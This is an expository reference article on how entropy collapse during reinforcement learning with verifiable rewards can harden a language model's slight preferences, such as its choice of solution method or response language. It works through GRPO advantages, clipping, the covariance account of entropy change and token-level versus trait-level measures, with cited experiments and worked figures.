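# How entropy collapse in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can harden slight preferences

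## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and what policy entropy measures

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, mainly mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more probable. As this continues, the model's answers to a given problem often become more alike.

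Suppose a model must find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It can solve a quadratic equation (method A) or try the factor pairs of 21 (method B), and both lead to 3 and 7. Before training, the model uses A in 55% of its answers and B in the other 45%. After training, it may use A almost every time, even though the checker compares only the final numbers and gives both methods the same mark.

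A trait is a property that a response can have or lack, such as using method A, being written in a particular language, or agreeing with the user. The trait rate is the share of the model's responses that show the trait. A model has a slight preference when one trait's rate is a little higher than the alternative's, such as 55% against 45%. The preference hardens when the rate moves toward 0% or 100% during training. This could happen for several reasons. Method A might earn slightly more reward after all, perhaps because it leads to fewer mistakes. Its head start might be enough, or the outcome might depend on luck in sampling. Method A might also tend to appear alongside something else that makes answers correct. Distinguishing these causes requires knowing how a training step changes the model's probabilities and what entropy, the usual measure of variety, captures.

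### Tokens, logits and temperature

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network computes one number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A sampler draws one token with these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network then computes new logits for the next position.

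Suppose the method depends on a single token, "Let" for the equation or "Try" for the search, and no other token has a real chance at that point. Logits of 2.2 and 2.0 give exponentials of 9.03 and 7.39, and so probabilities of 55% and 45%. Only the gap of 0.2 matters: adding 5 to both logits would change nothing. (The worked figures for this example, here and below, are calculations for this reference from the published formulas.)

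Sampling temperature divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the gap between the two logits doubles and the split becomes 60/40, and at 2 the gap halves and the split is about 52/48. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A greedy test would therefore show method A in 100% of answers both before and after hardening, so measuring a trait rate requires sampling at a temperature above zero. Training also samples above zero because it needs answers that differ. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026), for example, drew eight responses per prompt at temperature 1.0.

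The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. This distribution is called the policy and is usually written π(y | x) for a response y to a prompt x. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training.

### One training step

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI introduced the name RLVR in *Tulu 3* (2024). Earlier methods took rewards from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. For grade-school mathematics, the function extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the known solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other areas where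 answers can be checked this way, including code with unit tests, formal proofs and games. Yu and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 shows that the final answer is correct, but not that the steps before it are.

A common algorithm for turning these rewards into changes of the model's weights is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For one prompt, a step goes as follows:

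1. The sampler draws a group of rollouts from the current policy.
2. The checker assigns each rollout i a reward r_i, here 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each rollout, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation: A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. The update changes the weights so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

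Suppose the group has eight rollouts on the two-number problem, five using method A and three using method B, with one arithmetic slip under each method. Six rollouts earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, so the mean is 0.75 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. The four correct solutions by A and the two by B get the same advantage because the formula does not include the method.

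The advantages depend only on how many of the eight are correct:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |

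The advantages within a group always add up to zero, and the rarer outcome gets the advantage with the larger absolute value. When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) notes, so the rewards do not push the policy in any direction, whatever mixture of methods the group contains.

The size of the reward cancels out of the advantage. A reward of 10 for a correct answer, the value in *Tulu 3*, would make the mean and the standard deviation ten times as large and leave both advantage columns unchanged. The exact figures depend on the software. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses a standard deviation that divides by the group size, as above, while the default function in the PyTorch library divides by one less than the group size, which turns +0.58 and −1.73 into +0.54 and −1.62. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation and would use +0.25 and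 −0.75. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, while leaving it out weakens the signal from hard problems where a single rollout succeeded.

In step 4, every token of a rollout has the same advantage. For each token, the update moves the weights in the direction that raises the token's log probability, scaled by the advantage, so a negative advantage reverses the direction. A correct rollout by method A raises the probability of "Let" at the start, but also of its layout, its wording and any unnecessary steps before it reaches 3 and 7. GRPO does not identify which of these tokens made the answer correct. It relies on averages over many rollouts, in which tokens that do not affect correctness should appear about as often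 with positive advantages as with negative ones.

As Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, training systems usually collect rollouts for a batch of prompts, split the batch into several smaller ones and update the weights once for each. From the second update on, the policy differs slightly from the one that produced the rollouts, and two mechanisms limit how far it moves.

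*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (OpenAI, 2017) introduced clipping, which limits how much the training objective can gain from changing a token's probability in one update. With the common setting of 0.2, if a token had a probability of 0.50 when sampled, the objective stops increasing once that probability rises above 0.60 for a positive advantage, or falls below 0.40 for a negative one. The limit resets with each new batch, so a long series of updates can still move a probability from near 0 to near 1, or the reverse.

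A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, typically a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p / p_ref), which is 0.54 nats (a unit explained below) for a move from 55/45 to 99/1. DeepSeek multiplied the divergence by 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many later training setups for reasoning models turn the penalty off.

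### Entropy, log-odds and pass@k

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. The 55/45 split has an entropy of −(0.55 × ln 0.55 + 0.45 × ln 0.45) = 0.329 + 0.359 = 0.688 nats, just under the two-option maximum of ln 2 = 0.693. At 99/1 the entropy is 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056 nats, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The exponential of the entropy is often easier to picture because it gives an effective number of options. Yu and colleagues use it to count solution strategies. By that measure, the model has 1.99 methods at 55/45 and 1.06 at 99/1.

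The log-odds of a split are the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. For 55/45 this is ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20, and for 99/1 it is ln 99 = 4.6. When one token decides the method, the log-odds at temperature 1 equal the gap between the two logits, which is 2.2 − 2.0 in the example above. Hardening the preference from 55/45 to 99/1 then means widening that gap from 0.20 to 4.6.

| Method A / method B | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of methods | Log-odds of A |
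|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.693 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 55 / 45 | 0.688 | 1.99 | 0.20 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.562 | 1.75 | 1.10 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.325 | 1.38 | 2.20 |
| 99 / 1 | 0.056 | 1.06 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 / 0.1 | 0.008 | 1.01 | 6.91 |

At the top of the table, the step from an even split to a slight preference lowers entropy by only 0.005 nats, so the beginning of a drift would be easy to miss on an entropy curve. At the bottom, the trait rate rises by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, even though method B becomes ten times rarer and the log-odds rise by another 2.3. Entropy also doesn't show which method the model prefers. It is the same whether the model uses A 55% of the time or B 55% of the time, whereas the log-odds change sign.

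Training systems usually log policy entropy, which is an average over tokens rather than the entropy of a choice between two methods, as above. At each position of a rollout, the system computes the entropy of the next-token distribution over the entire vocabulary. It averages these values over the positions in the rollout and then over rollouts. A response of four tokens with entropies of 0.688, 0, 0.056 and 0 nats has an average of 0.186 nats. By comparison, a choice among 100,000 equally likely tokens has an entropy of 11.5 nats. Entropy collapse is a fast fall in policy entropy during training to a level so low that the policy puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens at almost every position.

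The entropy of the whole response is a different quantity, though Yu and colleagues warn that people often call both "policy entropy". It is defined by applying the formula for H to complete responses, −Σ π(y | x) ln π(y | x), where the sum runs over every text the model could write. That sum has too many terms to compute for answers of realistic length. Whole-response entropy also equals the sum of the token entropies along a rollout, averaged over rollouts, so it grows with response length, while the logged average is a rate per token. Two policies with the same logged figure can therefore differ widely in whole-response entropy if one writes much longer answers.

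A last measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For independent samples that are each correct with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, and OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that replacing it with an observed success rate gives estimates that are too low on average. The paper's estimator instead takes n sampled answers, c of them correct, and computes the chance that a random selection of k of the n contains a correct one. With 50 correct answers out of 200, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. Pass@k counts a correct answer the same whether it came from method A or method B, so if both methods solve a problem equally well, pass@k would not change even if the model stopped using B entirely.

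## Why entropy falls during training

Policy entropy usually falls steeply at the start of RLVR training and then stays low. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked this drop in 11 openly available base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and programming problems with eight rollouts per prompt, a clipping setting of 0.2 and no KL penalty, and they discarded prompts whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong.

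The runs lasted 2,400 gradient steps. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy came in the first 200 steps and 94% in the first 800. Accuracy on the validation problems rose at almost the same pace, with 76% of the gain by step 200 and 93% by step 800.

Entropy is already low when training starts. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. Entropy at the start was about 0.25 nats, equivalent to a choice among 1.28 equally likely options per token. Most of it was gone within 50 training steps.

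### The fitted relation between entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues found that one curve described their runs closely:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is validation accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each model and dataset. Under this relation, accuracy rises linearly as exp(H), the effective number of options per token, shrinks towards 1. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) equals 1 and accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a.

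With the invented values a = 0.5 and b = 0.95, the formula gives an accuracy of 31% at an entropy of 0.25 nats, 42% at 0.05 nats, and 45% at zero. When entropy has fallen from 0.25 to 0.05 nats, the model has lost four fifths of its entropy and made about four fifths of its total possible gain in accuracy.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of their Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict the next 200 steps, with a typical error of 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in programming. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME compute advantages differently, but all three followed the same curve, which suggests that a and b depend on the model and the training data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants changed smoothly with model size.

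However, a close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Entropy falls and accuracy rises early in training, then both level off, so almost any smooth curve would connect the two. At entropies as low as 0.25 nats, exp(H) is also hard to distinguish from the straight line 1 + H. Neither the fit nor the forecast shows that losing entropy raised accuracy.

Some later work adopted the relation unchanged. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), for example, treats b − a as the theoretical maximum reward of RL training. Cui and colleagues, however, cautioned that the relation might not be universal, noting that studies with other models or training data had seen different entropy patterns.

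Jin and colleagues tested the relation between entropy and accuracy by using an adjustable entropy bonus to hold entropy near its level before training, about 0.37 nats in their setup. If the relation held in general, accuracy should have stayed near its starting level too. Instead, accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, kept rising and ended above that of an ordinary GRPO run whose entropy had collapsed. They also computed rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The relation implies a strongly negative correlation on every benchmark, but only the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench had one, at −0.89. The five mathematics benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to +0.42, and an instruction-following benchmark reached +0.63.

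The curve therefore describes runs in which nobody intervenes on entropy, and the ceiling applies only if entropy runs out. Cui and colleagues likewise attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy and do not regard it as a built-in limit of reinforcement learning.

### Deriving the covariance result

To explain the fall, Cui and colleagues adapted a derivation by Jiacai Liu. It concerns a single position in a response, where each possible next token v has probability p_v and the entropy is H = −Σ p_v ln p_v.

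1. An update changes the logit of each token v by a small amount d_v.
2. Because only the gaps between logits matter, the softmax gives Δp_v ≈ p_v (d_v − d̄), where d̄ = Σ p_u d_u is the average change weighted by probability.
3. For small changes, ΔH ≈ −Σ Δp_v ln p_v − Σ Δp_v. The second sum is zero because probabilities always add up to one.
4. Putting step 2 into step 3 gives ΔH ≈ −Σ p_v (d_v − d̄) ln p_v, which is minus the covariance of ln p and d.

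A covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. Step 4 therefore means that entropy falls when an update raises the logits of tokens that are already likely.

The remaining step is to find which logits training raises. Let A_v be the advantage of token v: how much better responses score after v, on average, than responses from this position in general. With a learning rate η, an ordinary policy gradient step changes the logit by d_v = η p_v A_v. The natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move, gives the simpler d_v = η A_v. The entropy change is then

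ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, p·A) for the ordinary gradient, and

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, A) for the natural gradient.

Both versions assume that the logits at each position can move independently of those at other positions, although in a real network all positions share the same weights. Both also drop terms in η², which matter little when steps are small.

As an example, suppose that halfway through a solution the model can continue with "So", "Now" or "Wait", and that the solution ends correctly 70% of the time overall. The table gives two possible sets of success rates. (The figures for this example, here and below, are calculations for this reference from the published formulas. The advantages are not divided by a standard deviation.)

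| Token | Probability | ln p minus its mean | Success rate, case 1 | Advantage, case 1 | Success rate, case 2 | Advantage, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.70 | +0.45 | 80% | +0.10 | 65% | −0.05 |
| Now | 0.20 | −0.81 | 50% | −0.20 | 75% | +0.05 |
| Wait | 0.10 | −1.50 | 40% | −0.30 | 95% | +0.25 |

In case 1 the likely token is also the best one. Multiplying the probability, the deviation of ln p and the advantage in each row gives 0.031, 0.032 and 0.045, which add up to a covariance of 0.108. A natural gradient step with η = 1 should therefore lower the entropy by about 0.108 nats. Recomputing the softmax exactly gives probabilities of 0.765, 0.162 and 0.073, and the entropy falls by 0.111, from 0.802 to 0.691. The two unlikely tokens contribute more to this fall than "So" does, because they had little probability to begin with and lost some of it.

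In case 2, the rarest token is the best. The covariance is −0.061, and the entropy rises by 0.061 nats to 0.863. The ordinary gradient gives smaller changes with the same signs, −0.033 and +0.016. If all three tokens led to a correct answer 70% of the time, every advantage would be zero and neither formula would predict any change.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

Pretrained models tend to be reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the responses they assign higher probability are more often correct, so Case 1 is the common one. To check this, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without clipping and computed the covariance over whole responses instead of single tokens. The covariance was large in the early steps, when entropy fell fastest, then declined but stayed positive. It was also larger for easy prompts than for hard ones, where likely responses are less reliably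 correct.

Calibration changes during training. Jin and colleagues found that before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses higher probabilities than incorrect ones. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. A narrower gap would help explain why the covariance shrinks as training goes on.

The covariance term varies widely between tokens. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured a mean of 5.654 for the top 0.02% of tokens, against 0.003 for all tokens. The top half averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. By this measure, entropy falls because the positive terms slightly outweigh the negative ones.

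These token figures are rough because Cui and colleagues compared each token's log probability with the average for the whole batch, while the derivation calls for the average at that token's position. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, checked the batch version against measured entropy changes in three models and found correlations between roughly 0 and 0.05. Their own estimate, which uses the entropy at each position, reached 0.39 to 0.42. The weak correlations are a problem for the batch-average shortcut but don't affect the derivation.

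### Entropy-lowering and entropy-raising updates

In practice, an update starts from sampled tokens. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an update changes the logits when the sampled token has probability p and advantage A. The sampled token's logit changes by ηA(1 − p), and the logit of every other token v changes by −ηA p_v. Substituting these changes into step 4 above gives the effect on entropy. In the three-token example, with ηA = 1, reinforcing "So" lowers entropy by 0.141 nats, reinforcing "Now" raises it by 0.332, and reinforcing "Wait" raises it by 0.321. A negative advantage reverses the sign of each change.

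| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

In the bottom right cell, penalizing a rare token frees probability for the other tokens, and most of it goes to those that were already likely.

Xu and colleagues used this division to diagnose collapse. They estimated how much each token in a batch changed entropy, then added up the decreases and increases separately. They call the balance between the two totals entropy flow. The decreases consistently outweighed the increases. The net flow was strongly negative during the first 50 steps, when entropy dropped, and approached zero once there was little entropy left to lose. Their simplified formula switches sign at a probability of exp(−H), which is 0.45 in the example, whereas the full formula switches at about 0.60. The simplified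 formula may therefore misclassify some tokens of middling probability.

Entropy flow shows where the loss occurs, but not what causes the imbalance. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *STARE* that it isn't enough for likely tokens to be sampled more often and so receive most of the reinforcement. If the advantage is unrelated to which token was sampled, the effects on entropy cancel exactly on average. In the example, "So" appears 70% of the time and lowers entropy by 0.141 when it does, which contributes an average decrease of 0.099. The other two tokens appear less often but have larger effects, and together they raise entropy by the same 0.099. A persistent imbalance therefore requires some link between advantage and probability, which is the covariance discussed earlier.

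Once the surplus exists, it tends to sustain itself. As entropy falls, unlikely tokens appear in fewer rollouts, so training has fewer chances to reinforce a rare token that led to a correct answer. Luo and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing loop. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that a collapse is hard to reverse because the updates that would spread the distribution out again mostly depend on unlikely tokens, while sampling mostly produces likely ones.

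### Positive-advantage tokens

Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Reinforcing a sampled token takes probability from all the other tokens, and the sampled token is usually one that was already likely. A negative advantage does the opposite, taking probability away from likely tokens.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training one copy without the negative-advantage tokens and another without the positive-advantage tokens. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats in the first copy and 0.88 in the second, compared with 0.018 under ordinary GRPO. Both copies had somewhat lower average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks (42.3% and 42.7%) than ordinary GRPO (45.0%). Hao and colleagues ran a similar comparison and also found that entropy collapsed rapidly with only positive samples and stayed high with only negative samples.

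The experimental results are clear, but the explanation from sampling frequency conflicts with the cancellation that Luo and colleagues proved. A short calculation for this reference shows that, for a single prompt, raising the correct responses and lowering the wrong ones push the policy in the same direction on average, because raising all responses equally would have no effect. To a first approximation, the two restricted runs should therefore have changed entropy in the same direction. The gap between 0.015 and 0.88 nats must come from something the averaged formula leaves out, such as small groups of rollouts, repeated updates on one batch, clipping, or weights shared between positions. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

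*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) traces the early gains in performance to falling entropy in negative samples, the incorrect responses. This does not necessarily conflict with the account by Jin and colleagues. Reinforcing correct responses also changes the weights the model uses when it writes incorrect ones, so it could lower the entropy of the incorrect responses too.

### Repeated updates and narrow training data

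When one batch of rollouts serves for several updates, the data are off-policy from the second update on, meaning that a slightly older policy produced them. Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, starting from about 0.37 nats:

| Updates per batch | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
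| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

The last two columns are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Going from one update per batch to four cut the remaining entropy by 85% and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, while pass@64 fell by about three points. But more updates per batch also mean more updates in total, so these changes could be due to the age of the data or the amount of training.

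Entropy can collapse even without off-policy data. Xu and colleagues compared GRPO with eight updates per batch against a strictly on-policy version with one, and the two entropy curves were very similar. Both dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. The on-policy run had a learning rate nearly three times as high, to make up for its larger batches. This higher rate may be why it lost more entropy than the one-update run in the table.

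Entropy falls further when the training problems are less varied. Jin and colleagues built training sets of equal size by random sampling and by a clustering method meant to produce less varied problems. Models trained on the clustered sets ended with lower entropy at every size except 5,031 problems. Smaller sets also led to lower entropy. Yet a model trained on 616 clustered problems was about as accurate as one trained on the full set of roughly 17,000. A low final entropy can therefore reflect a lack of variety in the problems as well as progress in solving them.

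### The clipping asymmetry

*DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, pointed out that clipping restricts increases in probability more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. With the usual setting of ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping would let it rise to 0.999 in one round.

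The limit resets with each batch, but a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 and rises by the full 20% every time would still need 22 batches to pass 0.5 (a calculation for this reference), and it would have to appear in a correct rollout in each of them. Updates to other tokens can carry a token's probability past the limit, but the token itself stops contributing to the increase once it gets there. In the *DAPO* runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Hao and colleagues likewise found that most clipping in the first ten steps affected unlikely tokens.

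Clipping at the upper limit thus discards many updates that would raise entropy by reinforcing unlikely tokens. Clipping at the lower limit helps keep entropy up, because it stops a penalized token from losing more than about 20% of its probability in one round and so protects rare tokens from being pushed towards zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that splits the entropy change into parts from the reward, the lower limit and the upper limit. The signs of the two clipping parts depend on the fact that pretrained models put most of the probability on a few tokens, and other distributions could give different signs.

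Jin and colleagues saw the predicted pattern at the lower limit. Tightening it from 0.20 to 0.12 raised the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.047 nats, and loosening it to 0.28 lowered it to 0.016. (Loosening the upper limit is a common remedy for entropy collapse, taken up in a later section.)

### Where the explanations agree and compete

The covariance, the entropy flow and the grouping of tokens by advantage and probability all come from the same calculation of how a logit change affects entropy. In all three, reinforcing likely tokens lowers entropy and reinforcing unlikely ones raises it. Repeated updates and narrow data speed up or deepen the fall in entropy.

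Clipping is a separate mechanism, and the evidence suggests it plays the smaller part in ordinary training. When Jin and colleagues removed clipping, entropy still fell from about 0.37 to 0.067 nats, compared with 0.018 under the usual setting. This suggests that clipping accounted for about 14% of the entropy loss in that setup (calculated for this reference). That figure combines the opposing effects of the upper and lower clipping limits, so the upper limit alone may matter more. Entropy also collapsed in Xu and colleagues' strictly on-policy run, which had no clipping.

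If rewards are random, as when a coin toss decides each one, the advantage is unrelated to the response, so the covariance formula predicts that entropy stays constant. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that it fell when clipping was on. They say the prediction failed because the formula ignores clipping and drops the higher-order terms. The formula by Park and colleagues includes clipping. With random rewards, only its two clipping parts remain, so any change in entropy it predicts comes from clipping.

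The two groups disagree about how this fall in entropy affects accuracy. Some models score better on mathematics after training on random rewards, and Park and colleagues attribute this to the lower entropy that clipping causes. Chen and colleagues also saw gains in several model families, but concluded that neither the bias from clipping nor the drop in entropy caused them. In their experiments, making a policy more certain was not enough to make it more accurate.

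## Token entropy and the frequency of a trait are different quantities

Policy entropy is an average over every token of a response, while a trait such as the choice of method may depend on a single token. Comparing the two requires exact definitions. (Unless a source is named, the worked figures in this section are calculations for this reference.)

A trait is a rule g that assigns each possible response y the value 1 if the response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The trait rate for a prompt x is the total probability of the responses with value 1:

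q(x) = Σ π(y | x) g(y)

The sum runs over all responses, at a sampling temperature of 1. A slight preference has log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), close to zero. It hardens between two checkpoints (saved versions of the model) if the log-odds for the same prompts move further from zero in either direction. There is no set value at which a preference counts as hard. By contrast, Yu and colleagues track how many solution methods a model still uses, and call a drop in that number partial collapse only when it falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

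A trait's average rate across prompts also doesn't measure how much the model varies on each prompt. Suppose a model uses method A on every attempt at 55 problems out of 100 and method B on every attempt at the other 45. Its average rate of using A is 55%, though it never varies its method on the same problem. Training could turn a 55/45 split on each problem into this pattern without changing the average.

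The measured split also depends on which responses are counted. If A leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and B 60% of the time, a 55/45 split over all responses is a 62/38 split among the correct ones. Yu and colleagues count only correct answers whose reasoning a judge model also accepts, so that turning wrong answers into right ones isn't by itself measured as a loss of methods.

### The chain rule

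Every response either shows the trait or lacks it, so the entropy of the whole response splits exactly into two parts:

H(response) = H(trait) + H(response given trait)

H(trait) is the entropy of the two-way split. H(response given trait) is the entropy that remains once the trait is known. For two methods, it equals q times the entropy of the A responses plus (1 − q) times the entropy of the B responses.

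If responses are 1,000 tokens long and average 0.3 nats of entropy per token, the whole response has an entropy of 300 nats. That average is realistic, since *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured averages of 0.16 to 0.52 nats in four models trained with RLVR. A trait with two options can account for at most 0.69 of the 300 nats, or 0.23%. Hardening from 55/45 to 99/1 removes 0.63 nats, so if nothing else changed, the logged average would fall from 0.3000 to 0.2994.

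Usually something else does change, and its effect on total entropy can outweigh the trait's. If A responses have an entropy of 320 nats and B responses 280, the same hardening raises the total by about 17 nats, because the model now writes more A responses, which are more varied.

A policy whose token entropy has collapsed can still split evenly between two methods. Jin and colleagues measured 0.018 nats per token after GRPO training. At that rate, a 1,000-token response has 18 nats of entropy, 26 times the 0.69 nats needed for an even choice between two methods.

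The two quantities also depend on different correlations with advantage. Token entropy falls when more probable tokens tend to have higher advantage, as described in the previous section's covariance account, whereas a trait becomes more frequent when responses with the trait tend to have higher advantage. A later section develops this second relation using the Price equation.

### An even choice under collapsed entropy

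Suppose the first token of a 1,000-token response is "Let" or "Try" with equal probability, each word begins a different method, and the other 999 tokens are certain. The logged entropy, averaged over all the tokens, is 0.0007 nats. That is close to total collapse, but the model still uses each method half the time.

The closest real example is GTPO, a variant of GRPO and one of six algorithms that Yu and colleagues used to train models. GTPO drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but most of the variety in solution methods remained. At the end of training, the effective number of correct solution methods was 83.7% of its starting value in a model with 3 billion parameters and 85.9% in one with 7 billion.

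However, GTPO kept fewer methods than any of the other algorithms, and pass@64 on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 92.8% to 85.6% in the smaller model and from 94.8% to 89.6% in the larger one. If a choice between two methods starts at 55/45, keeping 84% of the effective number of methods means a split of about 79/21. So token entropy can fall to near zero while a preference hardens only part of the way.

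Entropy can fall this far because much of it is unrelated to the choice of method. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* found the largest reductions at tokens unrelated to the task objective. *BODHI* (2026) found that RLVR also lowered entropy significantly across 5,000 corridor positions in mazes. There is only one way to continue from such a position, so a model that becomes more certain there loses no alternative route.

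### One language with varied wording

Suppose a model answers in English 55% of the time and in Ukrainian 45% of the time, and training makes it answer only in English. If answers in the two languages were equally varied, and the English ones stay as varied as before, the entropy of a full response falls by only 0.69 nats, from a starting value of, say, 300. The entropy curve therefore looks flat even though the trait has hardened completely.

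*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports that training Llama-3.2-3B Instruct with GRPO on a Ukrainian translation of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, cut the share of Ukrainian words in the model's test answers from 82.9% to 0.3%. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points to 70.9%. High-entropy sampling strengthened the drift toward English in these experiments. But the model did not start with a slight preference for English, and reasoning in English solved more problems, so the example shows a trait becoming fixed under a real difference in reward.

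Wu and colleagues measured both token entropy and the spread of final answers, which can be treated as a trait with many possible values. They sampled 32 responses to each question in five mathematics benchmarks and computed the entropy of the final answers from how often each occurred.

| Models | Token entropy (nats) | Final-answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, before → after RLVR | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
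| DAPO-32B, before → after RLVR | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B, after RLVR | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B, after RLVR | 0.16 | 0.54 |

In the top two rows, token choices became less certain while final answers became more alike. AceReason and Skywork started from the same model, and the one with the lower token entropy had the more varied answers. The reward acts directly on final answers, so training is meant to concentrate them to some extent. A trait that doesn't affect the reward might behave differently, but its entropy can diverge from token entropy for the same mathematical reason.

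### Entropy at decision points

The average also combines tokens with very different entropies. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME problems at temperature 1.0. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, while the top 20% were above 0.672 nats. That threshold is almost exactly the entropy of a 60/40 choice, so a 55/45 choice between methods would fall in the top 20%.

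The tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy "forking tokens". Lowering the sampling temperature only at these tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only at the rest.

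They then trained models with *DAPO*, using only the updates from forking tokens. Average accuracy over 16 attempts was as follows:

| Model | Test | All tokens | Forking tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 55.8% | 63.5% |
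| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens led to much lower accuracy. The positions of the forking tokens hardly changed during training. After 1,360 steps of training the 14-billion-parameter model on all tokens, its top 20% of tokens by entropy still overlapped with the base model's by 87%.

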